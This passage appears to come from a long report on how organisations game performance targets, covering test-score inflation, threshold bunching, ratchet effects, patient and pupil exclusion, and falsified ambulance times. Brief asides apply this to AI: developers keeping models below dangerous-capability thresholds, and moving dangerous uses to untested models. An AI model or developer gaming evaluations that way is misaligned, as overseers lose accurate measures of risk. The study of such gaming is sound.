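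Klein's team also gave three other tests in mathematics and science to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlations between schools' state scores and their results on the other tests were only −0.07 to 0.21. If every school's scores were inflated by the same amount, the schools would still rank in the right order. The low correlations may mean that inflation differs a lot between schools, in which case a regime could sanction the wrong ones. However, the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

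They also said they did not know why the state and national results diverged. Intensive preparation was a plausible reason. Texas wrote new questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones in type, wording, graphics and content, and the state released each test after use. Some schools had hired outside contractors to help raise scores.

### What changed in Chicago

Jacob had several years of records on individual pupils from before and after a change in the stakes, which the Texas study lacked. From 1996–97, Chicago required pupils in grades three, six and eight to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who failed went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could be reassigned or dismissed.

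By 2000, scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading than earlier trends and the mix of pupils would have predicted. Other large Midwestern cities without such a policy saw no similar rise. But when the policy began, Chicago pupils' scores showed no comparable jump on a state exam that did not count towards these sanctions. The 2005 journal version, *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, limits this last finding to younger pupils.

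Jacob argued in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that comparing the two exams cannot settle whether most of the gain was inflation, even though that is the natural conclusion. The state exam had more problem-solving and less plain computation than the Iowa test. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state exam once the Iowa test decided their future, which would hold down their state scores even if they had learned more. Over the whole decade, Chicago's scores rose by roughly similar amounts on both exams, and the state scores had simply started to improve before the policy.

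He therefore looked at individual questions. Some year groups had taken an identical form of the Iowa test, so he could see which questions pupils got right more often after the change. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. The test put considerable weight on computation, which is probably also easier to teach, so one would expect this pattern if teachers had aligned their lessons with the test.

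In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 points on the first fifth. Jacob attributes this to pupils who used to give up but now kept concentrating to the end. This makes scores from the later years a better guide to what pupils can do, but also means that part of the rise came from effort on the day rather than learning. Random guessing could account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of the gains, and cheating for much less.

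So the rise in Chicago's scores seems to have come from harder work in the exam room, a shift towards arithmetic and some real learning, in uncertain proportions. Comparing two tests can show that a gain on one does not carry over to the other, but explaining why requires something like Jacob's question-by-question analysis.

### When teaching to the test is what was wanted

Jacob also makes the best case that a gain can be meaningful without generalising, provided that pupils understand more and that what they understand is worth knowing. Koretz had written that better mastery of the sample "is of no interest" unless it shows better mastery of the domain. Jacob asks whether this is true when children have become better at adding fractions or finding the main idea of a passage. In Chicago's low-achieving schools, pupils improved in problem-solving and data analysis as well as in arithmetic,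 which would be surprising if these schools had only drilled the easiest material.

This is a good argument about whether pupils benefit, but it does not make the score accurate. In the example, pupils gained 16 tested topics and lost 20 others. They benefited if a tested topic is worth more than 1.25 times as much as an untested one. The government would still be wrong to announce that pupils now know 90 per cent of the subject.

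Teaching to the test is exactly what the overseer wanted only if the test meets two conditions. The first is that the test either covers everything that matters, in proportion to its importance, or samples the subject so unpredictably that teachers cannot tell what to leave out. New questions each year are not enough if they follow the old pattern, as they did in Texas. The national test does better because each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test as a whole can cover far more of the subject. But it yields no scores for individual pupils or schools, so in that form it could not support sanctions against them.

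The other condition is that there should be no easier way to get a question right than to have the skill it is meant to test. A typing test comes close to meeting both conditions, because practising for it is practising typing. A multiple-choice test of writing does not, since a pupil can learn to spot the faulty sentence without learning to write a good one. Most tests of school subjects fall in between. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) concluded that policymakers cannot rely on alignment alone. He recommended redesigning tests to limit score inflation and making other changes, such as using several measures.

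### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A teacher who coaches pupils for a test may know that the score will exaggerate what they have learned. But people can also come to treat the measure as if it were the goal, without any wish to deceive. Researchers in management accounting call this surrogation. For example, a manager responsible for improving customer satisfaction may start to believe that the survey score is the same thing as satisfaction, and so see nothing wrong with doing whatever raises the score.

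Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term "surrogation" for treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, and studied it experimentally in *Lost in Translation* (2012). They wanted to separate surrogation from self-interest, since a manager who earns a bonus for a high score has a reason to pursue it whatever he believes. Paying managers according to a measure made them more likely to surrogate. But the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure meant giving up money, which someone who only wanted the bonus would not have done. Basing pay on several measures of the same strategy, instead of one, reduced the extra surrogation that came from the incentive.

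These were business decisions, and it is unclear how much teaching to the test in schools has the same cause. If much of it does, stricter penalties for gaming would be a poor remedy, because people who mistake the score for the goal do not think they are gaming anything. The speaker Koretz criticised may have been one of them. He suspected that a different test would have shown that her pupils knew less than their scores implied. That result might have changed her mind, while a warning about dishonesty would not.

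## Cut-offs, rankings and rising targets

Teachers working towards a test score still have to decide which pupils to help, and the form of the target affects that decision. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 60 and, without extra help, ten pupils at a school would score 40, ten would score 56 and ten would score 80. The school has 20 hours of extra help to give, and each hour raises one pupil's score by 2 points.

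Each pupil at 56 needs two hours of help to pass, so 20 hours is enough for all ten of them. Each pupil at 40 needs ten hours, so 20 hours is enough for only two. If the ten pupils at 40 shared the 20 hours equally, each would reach 44 and none would pass. The pupils at 80 pass without help.

| Who gets the 20 hours | Passes (of 30) | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 58.7 |
| Two pupils at 40 | 12 | 60 |
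| All ten pupils at 56 | 20 | 60 |
| Pupils at 80 | 10 | 60 |

The help adds 40 marks in total, whichever pupils receive it. If the government judges the school by its average mark, the school has no reason to favour any group. If it counts passes, help for the pupils at 56 is worth five times as much to the school as help for those at 40. This is a threshold effect, in which effort or results cluster around a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes who benefits. With a pass mark of 50, only help for the pupils at 40 would add any passes, and it would add four.

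### Which pupils gained

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who sat the Illinois state test in 2002, just after No Child Left Behind had raised the stakes, with fifth-graders who sat it the year before. Because they had each pupil's third-grade scores, they could compare pupils who had started at the same level.

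Pupils in the middle of the range did better in both reading and mathematics than similar pupils had done a year earlier. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The researchers found a similar pattern among fifth-graders after Chicago's own reforms of 1996. Some of these gains may be score inflation, because they were measured on the high-stakes tests, but even inflated gains show which pupils teachers focused on.

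The weakest pupils lose out only if the cut-off is too high for them to reach. In North Carolina it was so low that 96 per cent of pupils passed, and the pupils near the cut-off were among the weakest in the state. *Incentive Design in Education* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2020) uses the introduction of No Child Left Behind there in 2002–03 to estimate how teachers divided their effort. It predicts each pupil's score from earlier data and treats systematic gains above the prediction as a sign of extra effort. Effort was greatest for pupils whose predicted scores were near the cut-off, and declined with distance above or below it.

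They then simulated what would happen if the state changed the target, adjusting the rewards so that every version cost the same. Raising the target from the 20th percentile of predicted scores to the 40th increased average effort enough to add 0.06 standard deviations to scores. It also increased the variance of scores, their measure of inequality, by 18 per cent. A further rise to the 60th percentile added only another 0.04 standard deviations and increased the variance by 27 per cent. Up to a point, a higher target brings more pupils within reach of it, but they are increasingly pupils who were already doing well.

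One way to soften this trade-off is to offer larger rewards when weaker pupils pass. In simulations with the target at its actual level, this raised average effort by about 0.03 standard deviations and cut the variance by 7.5 per cent, at no extra cost. Another way is to base each pupil's target on their earlier score, which is known as a value-added target. Every pupil can then be close to their target, and inequality in teachers' effort fell by as much as 90 per cent. But equal effort leaves existing gaps between pupils in place. A government that mainly wanted to narrow those gaps could do better with a fixed target below about the 30th percentile, which concentrates effort on the weakest pupils.

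These results come from a model, and no state has tried most of the schemes in it. The model also estimates effort from scores on the high-stakes test, so coaching that raised those scores would count as effort.

### The last minutes before four hours

A hospital can respond to a cut-off within minutes, whereas pupils' scores take months to change. From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours. If patients left when their treatment finished, the number leaving each minute should fall smoothly as the wait gets longer. Bevan and Hood cite an early study that instead found a peak at four hours. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes a large spike just before four hours in the national figures for 2007–08.

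Some hospitals dealt with most patients quickly and had no rush before the deadline, while at others a substantial share of patients left in the last ten minutes. The spike in departures appears where a department would otherwise have missed the deadline for many patients, so a target does not automatically produce one.

A spike alone does not show whether staff treated patients faster or changed the recorded time. Deaths help separate the two, because a target should not affect the minute in which a patient dies. CHKS, a health-data company, found more than 300 deaths recorded in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st, so some of those times must reflect how staff kept the records. But deaths are a small share of departures, and staff may record them differently, so these figures do not show how much of the whole spike is false.

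Some of the change was certainly real. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used bunching methods, which compare the actual distribution with an estimate of what it would be without the cut-off. It found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, while doctors gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people to hospital. Mortality fell by 14 per cent. Crowding at a cut-off shows that the target changed behaviour, but the people affected may be better off.

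A cut-off also has a weakness on its far side. Once a patient has waited four hours and one minute, the hospital has already failed to meet the standard for her, and a wait of nine hours counts no worse. An average would keep counting. In 2019 an official review of the English target proposed mean waiting time as one of its replacements, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*

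Performance can also crowd around a target from above because, as Bevan and Hood point out, an organisation comfortably past its target has a reason to let its performance slip back towards it. English ambulance services seemed to aim to reach only the required 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. There were strong allegations that some had met this target by moving depots from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people in that time. This would also explain why they stopped near 75 per cent, since rural patients would then usually wait longer than eight minutes.

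### When someone must be last

Under a ranking, whether a school is sanctioned depends on how other schools perform. If the government sanctions the bottom tenth, a tenth of schools will face sanctions however good they all become. With a fixed cut-off, such as requiring at least half the pupils to pass, every school can escape sanctions by improving.

Ranking schools against each other has some advantages for the overseer. The government does not have to know what level is achievable, and schools cannot all meet an easy target and then stop trying. A school also cannot aim to do just enough, because it does not know in advance how the others will do. A school that believes it is safely in the middle may still relax, but this is riskier than relaxing under a fixed target.

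The drawback of ranking schools is that one school's improvement worsens another's position, so a head teacher who has found a better way to teach reading has less reason to share it with the school next door. Ranking can also spread gaming. Suppose two equally good hospitals can each add five points to their score by relabelling some cases. They tie if neither relabels, but if only one does, the other comes last. Both therefore have a reason to relabel, and if both do, they tie again with worse data and no better care.

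Rankings also attach different consequences to small differences in performance. If the last two schools in a table are half a point apart, chance may decide which of them the government sanctions. The lower school may be much better than it was five years ago, and better than most schools were then, but a table that lists only positions doesn't show this.

### Why a wise director never reaches 125 per cent

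Targets can also compare each organisation with its own past instead of with other organisations, which seems fairer to a school with poor pupils or a factory with old machines. Soviet planners routinely set an enterprise's target for next year from what it had produced this year. This gave directors a reason to exceed the target only slightly, since a large excess would raise the next one sharply. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958, in a line that Bevan and Hood quote, that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

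A director who produced 125 per cent of the plan would get that year's praise or bonus, but the next plan would start from that higher level. People therefore hold back because good results raise their future targets, which is known as the ratchet effect. It affects only those who expect to still be in the job when the target rises. A director about to retire can produce as much as possible and leave the higher target to a successor.

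Macartney (2014), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, sets out a simple version of a model that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1980. Let q be this year's output, and let next year's target be αq, where α is the share of this year's output that carries over into the target. The agent earns r for each unit above the target, and values a pound next year at δ pounds now. An extra unit of output then earns r today but costs αr next year, which is worth δαr today. The agent therefore keeps working until the cost of one more unit equals:

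r(1 − δα)

Without a ratchet, the agent would continue until that cost reached r. Suppose r is 10, δ is 0.9 and the cost of the next unit always equals the number of units already made. The agent produces 10 units if the target does not depend on past output, 5.5 if half of this year's output carries over into next year's target, and 1 if all of it does. In the last case, the agent loses almost all of this year's gain through lower pay next year.

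An overseer would find this hard to detect. In the model, the agent holds back by the same amount every year, so output is steady and looks like the best the agent can do. Another kind of badly designed target could produce the same steady shortfall.

### A test in North Carolina

Macartney solved this problem by finding agents whose good results would raise their own later targets for different lengths of time. From 1996–97, North Carolina paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if its pupils' scores grew by more than a target amount. The target for each year group depended on the same pupils' scores the year before, so a strong result in fifth grade made the sixth-grade target harder to meet.

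Some North Carolina schools end at fifth grade and others continue to eighth. At a school that ends at fifth grade, the principal can push for the highest possible fifth-grade scores, because the pupils then leave and another school has to meet the harder target those scores create. A principal whose school continues to eighth grade would have to meet that target herself. If the ratchet effect is real, fifth-grade scores should have risen more at the schools that end at fifth grade.

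Macartney (2015), in the revised version of the paper, compares the rise in combined reading and mathematics scores after the scheme began, allowing for differences in pupils, school location and teachers' licensing-test scores:

| Rise in score, in points | Schools ending at fifth grade | Schools ending at eighth grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Fourth grade | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |

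The fourth-grade row accounts for the possibility that the two kinds of school were diverging for other reasons. Most of the schools that continued to eighth grade were rural, for example, and a change in the rural population should affect fourth and fifth grades alike. Macartney therefore subtracts the fourth-grade difference from the fifth-grade one, which leaves 0.99 points, or 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation. Other versions of the estimate are as low as 4.7 per cent. For comparison, earlier research estimates that differences between teachers contribute 8 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation.

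The estimate was larger, at 1.66 points, among schools that never changed which grades they taught. It was also largest when Macartney dated the reform to its actual year rather than another year. A comparison with schools that end at sixth grade gave similar results, but these were no longer statistically significant once he excluded schools that had changed their grades, which left only 36 schools ending at sixth grade.

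Macartney concludes that changes in effort were probably the main cause of this pattern. Some principals did move teachers, and moving the best ones into fifth grade could have produced the same pattern without anyone working harder. But about half of the effect came from teachers who had stayed in the same grade, which reassignment cannot explain.

A school whose pupils leave after fifth grade can coach them for the test and leave the next school to improve on an inflated score. A school that keeps its pupils has less reason to coach them, because it would have to improve on that score itself. The gap may therefore reflect some coaching at the first kind of school as well as some holding back at the second, and a second test without stakes would be needed to tell them apart.

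Besides schools and Soviet factories, the ratchet effect appeared clearly in the cost targets of English health care in the 1990s, according to research cited by Bevan and Hood. They also explain why it is hard to remove. An overseer can stop organisations from settling at a fixed line by basing each target on past results, but this gives them a reason to hold back. If the overseer returns to one line for everybody, organisations crowd at that line again. Macartney's model suggests a compromise, in which the target carries over less of each year's result. This reduces the penalty for doing well but also makes the current target easier to meet, which weakens the incentive the target was meant to provide.

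### When a higher reading brings more duties

Schools and hospitals face sanctions for low scores, so they hold back only to avoid higher targets later. Some other regimes give people a reason to keep scores low from the start, because a high score brings extra duties. Thresholds for dangerous abilities in AI models are an example.

Capital rules give the world's largest banks a reason to stay below a cut-off. Under rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, each bank gets a score for how much damage its failure would do, based on its size, its links with other banks and similar indicators. In the basic scheme, a bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital worth at least 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 230, then rises again at 330 and so on. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets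 that lowered its score from 235 to 229 would need €2.5 billion less capital.

The score has relied mainly on year-end figures. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their surcharges. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score, and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Banks also have reason to shrink in December because customers trade less over the holidays and some bank taxes depend on year-end figures, but this would not by itself explain why the banks with the most to gain from a lower score shrank most.

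Such a bank can let short-term loans run out in the last week of December and make new ones in January without misreporting anything, because its accounts for 31 December are correct. To detect the adjustment, researchers need figures from before and after the reporting date. A fall followed by a quick rebound suggests that the bank shrank for the measurement, whereas a lasting fall suggests that the surcharge made the bank less risky, as intended.

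French employment law gives firms a similar reason to stay small, but all year round. A firm that reaches 50 employees has traditionally had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large redundancies, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines gradually with size, but they found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. More than twice as many firms were recorded with 49 employees as with 50.

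From the shape of this distribution, they estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of national income if wages are slow to fall, and 1.3 per cent if wages adjust freely. Most of the loss in their model comes from larger firms that pay the cost and hire fewer people, and from the unemployment that follows when wages do not adjust, rather than from the firms at 49.

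These estimates depend on the firms really having 49 employees. The researchers found that firms just below the line were unusually productive for their size, as expected if they would otherwise have grown. But a firm with 55 workers that reported 49 would also look unusually productive, because the calculation would divide its output among too few people. A firm might also split itself into two companies, much as a landholder can clear forest in patches too small for satellites to detect.

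A second count of the same workers is more informative. French firms report their headcount to the tax authorities, but they also file payroll records that list individual employees. These records are harder to understate because wages and social insurance depend on them. If firms really stopped hiring, the pile-up just below 50 employees should be equally large in both sources. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* and attributed much of the pile-up to under-reporting. To that extent, the rules held back growth less than the tax data suggest, but they also failed to protect workers whose firms had passed 50 employees without reporting it.

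## Moving hard cases and harm out of view

Displacement can improve a result without any false figures. This makes it different from false reporting, such as a firm with 55 employees claiming to have 49. If a hospital stops operating on its sickest patients, fewer people die in its operating theatres because those patients no longer enter the figures. If an emergency department leaves patients outside in an ambulance, part of their wait goes unmeasured.

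Displacement is hard to prove because the mix of cases also changes for reasons unrelated to the target. Patients may get healthier over time, and pupils leave schools because their families move. To tell the difference, researchers have to study the people and places the indicator leaves out.

### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon figures that November. Both states adjusted the death rates in these "report cards" for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking hard cases.

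Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients, of whom 80 have a 1 per cent risk of dying and 20 have a 10 per cent risk. She can expect 2.8 deaths. If she turns away ten of the high-risk patients, she can expect 1.8 deaths among 90 patients, and her death rate falls from 2.8 to 2 per cent. But if those ten have a 15 per cent risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 rise to 3.3.

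She would get no credit for this under a perfect adjustment, because a surgeon with healthier patients would be expected to have fewer deaths. In practice, the adjustment can use only what is in the records, and a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more. The records may list diabetes, for example, without showing how severe it is.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two reasons why surgeons might avoid very sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. First, results for these patients are less predictable, and a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals improve it. Second, weaker surgeons get almost the same results as the best surgeons when they treat healthy patients, so treating them makes the difference in skill hard to see.

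Earlier evidence on the report cards conflicted. Studies of New York found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply. Yet in one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. The favourable studies looked only at patients who had the operation, so they could not show what happened to those whom surgeons turned away.

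Dranove's team therefore also followed people who had had heart attacks. Bypass surgery is usually planned, which gives surgeons some choice of patients, but a heart attack is an emergency and usually brings the patient to hospital whatever the surgeons would prefer. If elderly heart patients in the two states were simply becoming healthier, this should have shown up in both groups. The researchers used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, for 1987 to 1994. Their main gauge of how ill patients had been was hospital spending on them in the year before admission:

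| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Only the bypass patients in the two report-card states had become noticeably healthier. With controls for hospital characteristics and national trends, their illness severity fell by about 4 to 5 per cent, and heart-attack patients showed no such fall. This is good evidence that doctors were selecting patients.

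Some of the reshuffling may have been useful. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before, so the hardest cases were increasingly going to teaching hospitals. If these hospitals are better at treating such cases, as the researchers assume, the report cards helped send patients to the right hospitals.

But many of the sickest patients received less treatment. Bypass surgery became more common among heart-attack patients, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1 per cent. The whole increase went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Those who had been in hospital got fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside. The report cards did not cover angioplasty, so Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of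 very sick patients.

These patients did worse, while healthier heart-attack patients gained slightly. The sicker patients' rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to the change among healthier patients, on a base of 9.4 per cent. Their rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points on the same comparison, on a base of 5.5 per cent. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two assumptions about when the report cards took effect.

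When the team looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore looked successful or harmful depending on whether researchers counted only the patients who had surgery or everyone who might have needed it.

Operating on fewer very frail patients would have been an improvement if surgeons had been operating on them too readily, but the worse outcomes suggest this was not the main effect. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run effects could be positive.

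California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation. A hospital could not improve its heart-attack figures by declining to operate, because the patient would still count. The researchers found no robust evidence of patient selection in these states, and heart-failure rates among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. However, these reports used cruder data, and the researchers doubted that the reports influenced doctors much, which would also explain the lack of selection.

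### Suspensions around test dates

Most public schools cannot refuse pupils as a surgeon can refuse patients, but they can suspend them. The economist David Figlio studied whether Florida schools used suspensions to keep weak pupils out of the state test. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), his data covered 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years.

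Weak pupils might misbehave more as a test approaches, which would also raise their suspensions. Figlio therefore used only incidents for which the school had suspended two pupils, and compared their punishments. In 60 per cent of these incidents, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Schools punished low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones all year, but the gap grew substantially around the test dates.

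The gap in punishment between weaker and stronger pupils grew only in the grades that sat the test. At the time, these were grades 4, 8 and 10 for reading and writing and grades 5, 8 and 10 for mathematics. If teachers had lost patience with weak pupils by that point in the year, weak ninth-graders should have received harsher punishments too. The weaker pupil may sometimes have behaved worse in the incident, but that would explain the pattern only if it happened more often around test dates, and only in tested grades.

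A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that the tactic would no longer help schools, because the state had based rewards on improvement since 2002. This removes much of the incentive, since pupils with low scores can improve a lot. But a school could still benefit from suspending the pupils it expected to improve least.

### Tanzania's ranking without formal sanctions

Tanzania's experience suggests that schools can have a reason to exclude pupils even without the penalties that Florida's schools faced. In 2013, the Tanzanian government launched a programme called Big Results Now in Education, under which it ranked every primary school by its average score in the national leaving exam. Pupils sit this exam at the end of seventh grade, and their results determine whether they can go on to secondary school.

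The ranking carried no formal sanction, and Cilliers, Mbiti and Zeitlin (2020), in *Can Public Rankings Improve School Performance?*, found that low-ranked schools did not lose teachers, textbooks or grants. Parents were also unlikely to put pressure on schools, because only 22 per cent of the parents who chaired school committees could estimate their school's rank in its district, compared with nearly 75 per cent of head teachers.

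The pressure came from officials, who had signed performance contracts and were expected to show better results. Some of them said the programme's initials should stand for "Better Resign Now". The researchers learned in interviews that some district officers gathered all their head teachers and publicly berated the schools at the bottom.

Schools at the bottom of a ranking often improve the following year anyway, because very bad results are partly bad luck. To allow for this, Cilliers and colleagues compared schools with similar scores but different district ranks. This was possible because districts varied so much that a school with the national average score in 2011 could be in the bottom 5 per cent of one district or the top 5 per cent of another. They then checked whether a low rank made more difference after the reform than before.

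In the year after a school came in the bottom tenth of its district, its pass rate rose by nearly 6 percentage points relative to schools in the middle. Such schools had a pass rate of 15 per cent before the reform. About two more pupils passed, but about two fewer sat the exam, out of an average of 47.

The missing pupils might have stayed away on exam day, repeated sixth grade or moved to another school. Enrolment records for 2015 and 2016 make all of these unlikely as the main explanation:

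- Seventh-grade enrolment fell by about as much as the number of exam-takers, so the pupils had not simply missed the exam.
- Sixth-grade enrolment did not rise, as it would have if schools had held pupils back.
- Enrolment in lower grades did not change, although parents who wanted a better school would presumably have moved younger children too.
- Neighbouring schools did not gain seventh-graders.

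Cilliers and colleagues conclude that the schools induced some pupils to drop out altogether. The evidence for this is weaker than for exam results, because the enrolment records don't go back to before the reform. The researchers also narrowly failed to reject, at the usual 5 per cent level, the possibility that all the missing pupils had moved to nearby schools.

Excluding pupils accounts for only a small part of the higher pass rate. If 15 per cent of 47 pupils would have passed, removing two who would have failed raises the pass rate to less than 16 per cent. Average scores would also still have risen with the missing pupils included, unless those pupils would have averaged below 27 out of 250, about the level of the worst school in the data. Sending pupils home cannot directly increase the number who pass.

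The remaining pupils therefore did better in the exam, though some of the improvement may reflect coaching. A separate test of fourth-graders showed no detectable change. For roughly every extra pupil who passed, another left before the final year of primary school, and the published ranking did not show these departures.

### Ambulances outside the hospital

Under England's star ratings, hospitals also found ways to improve their measured waiting times without excluding patients. The four-hour limit for emergency departments did not start while a patient was in an ambulance outside. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients there until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours.

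Suppose an ambulance arrives at 2 p.m., the patient waits inside it for 70 minutes, and the department discharges her at 7 p.m. She has spent five hours at the hospital, but the recorded time is 3 hours and 50 minutes, which meets the target. The crew cannot answer another emergency call during those 70 minutes. If someone else waits longer for an ambulance as a result, the delay counts against the ambulance service and not the hospital.

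A line of ambulances may mean that the hospital is gaming the target, or that the department is full and nobody is free to take over from the crews. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need the ambulance service's arrival times and the hospital's records of free staff and space. If the delay were deliberate, crews would wait even when the department had room for their patients, particularly when it was close to missing its target. Starting the clock when the ambulance arrives should also shorten deliberate queues, but it would do little if the department were full.

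Nobody knows how many of the queues were deliberate. The risk that harm will be moved out of view arises wherever an indicator covers only part of a process. It would arise in AI evaluations if a developer could move a dangerous use from a tested model to an untested one.

### Brazil's list of municipalities

In 2007, 36 municipalities accounted for 45 per cent of the deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, according to the research group Climate Policy Initiative. The following year, Brazil's environment ministry put them on a public list of priority municipalities. It added seven more in 2009 and seven in 2011. The federal environmental police concentrated on these places, fining offenders and banning production on farms with illegal clearing. Listing also brought political pressure and economic sanctions, including limits on credit.

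The official criteria did not specify exactly which municipalities would go on the list. In *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest*, Assunção, McMillan and colleagues (2022) used the data to infer a threshold rule that reproduces the 2008 choices with 98 per cent accuracy. The rule depends on how much forest a municipality had lost, not on whether its losses were rising or falling. To leave the list, a municipality had to bring clearing below 40 square kilometres a year and enter at least 80 per cent of its eligible private land in a public register of mapped properties.

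A single rancher has little influence on whether a municipality meets that limit, so the list itself gives him only a weak reason to stop clearing, and the police give him a stronger one. Assunção and Rocha (2019), in *Getting greener by going black*, found that the list reduced clearing mainly through monitoring and law enforcement, and that it had no effect on farm production or lending.

Deforestation was falling across the Brazilian Amazon in these years, perhaps partly because commodity prices changed. Assunção and McMillan's team therefore used the change in unlisted municipalities to estimate what would have happened in the listed ones without the list. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2008, which makes the comparison more credible. The team estimates that the list cut deforestation in the listed municipalities by 43 per cent in 2009–10.

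Ranchers could have responded to the list by clearing forest in neighboring unlisted municipalities. This would also have made the list look more effective than it was, because clearing would have risen in the comparison group. To check for this, the researchers separated out the unlisted municipalities that were close to listed ones and had already lost a lot of forest.

Clearing in these neighbouring municipalities fell. Landholders there may have expected the police to come to them next. The list saved an estimated 3,050 square kilometres of forest in the listed municipalities and another 1,102 in their neighbours. Treating the neighbours as unaffected would have understated the benefit. Some ranchers may still have moved their clearing to neighbouring municipalities, but the policy must have deterred more clearing there than it attracted. The comparison covers only the Amazon, so it would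 miss any clearing that moved to Brazil's savanna.

### Clearings too small for the satellites

Ranchers could also stay where they were and clear smaller patches. The official annual survey of the Amazon, which uses satellite images, left out clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. The faster alerts that guided the police were designed to find clearings of at least 25 hectares. A rancher who wanted 30 hectares of new pasture could clear six separate patches of 5 hectares each, and none would appear in the official figures.

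Researchers disagree about how often this happened. Small patches made up a growing share of recorded clearing after enforcement tightened, and some researchers take this as a sign that landholders were avoiding detection. But that share also rises if the police just stop large clearings. Suppose a municipality loses 800 hectares a year in large patches and 200 in small ones, and the police then cut the large clearings to 300. The share in small patches doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, although the area cleared in small patches has not changed.

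Comparing the official survey with finer satellite images gives better evidence, because it can find clearings that the survey missed. However, some images also show fires, storm damage or the felling of planted trees as forest loss. The estimate of 43 per cent comes from comparing listed and unlisted municipalities, so missed clearings would change it little if landholders in both had switched to small patches to the same degree. The estimate is too high if the switch was greater in listed municipalities, which is plausible because they had more police.

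Property boundaries would help to settle this. A family farm that clears 3 hectares a year may always have done so, while a large ranch that used to clear 100 hectares at a time and now clears scattered patches of 5 has probably changed its methods to avoid detection. Municipalities had to complete a register of these boundaries before they could leave the list, but most landholders had not yet registered when the list began, so the register is less useful for showing how each property cleared its forest before 2008.

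## Misreporting, and conduct that changes only under test

A rancher who clears many small patches leaves the satellite record accurate but incomplete. Someone can also falsify a record, for example by entering 8 minutes for an ambulance that took 9. In other cases the record is true but the conduct it describes is not typical, as with the banks that shrink for their year-end accounts. An auditor can catch the false ambulance time by comparing records with events, but to detect the bank's temporary change, the auditor would need evidence from a day when the bank did not expect to be measured.

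### Ambulances that arrived in exactly 8 minutes

During a routine review of one English ambulance service, inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that some response times had missed the 8-minute target and staff had "corrected" them to less than 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin report that staff did this mainly because they felt under pressure to record the right answer. The inspectors then reanalysed the records of every service in England.

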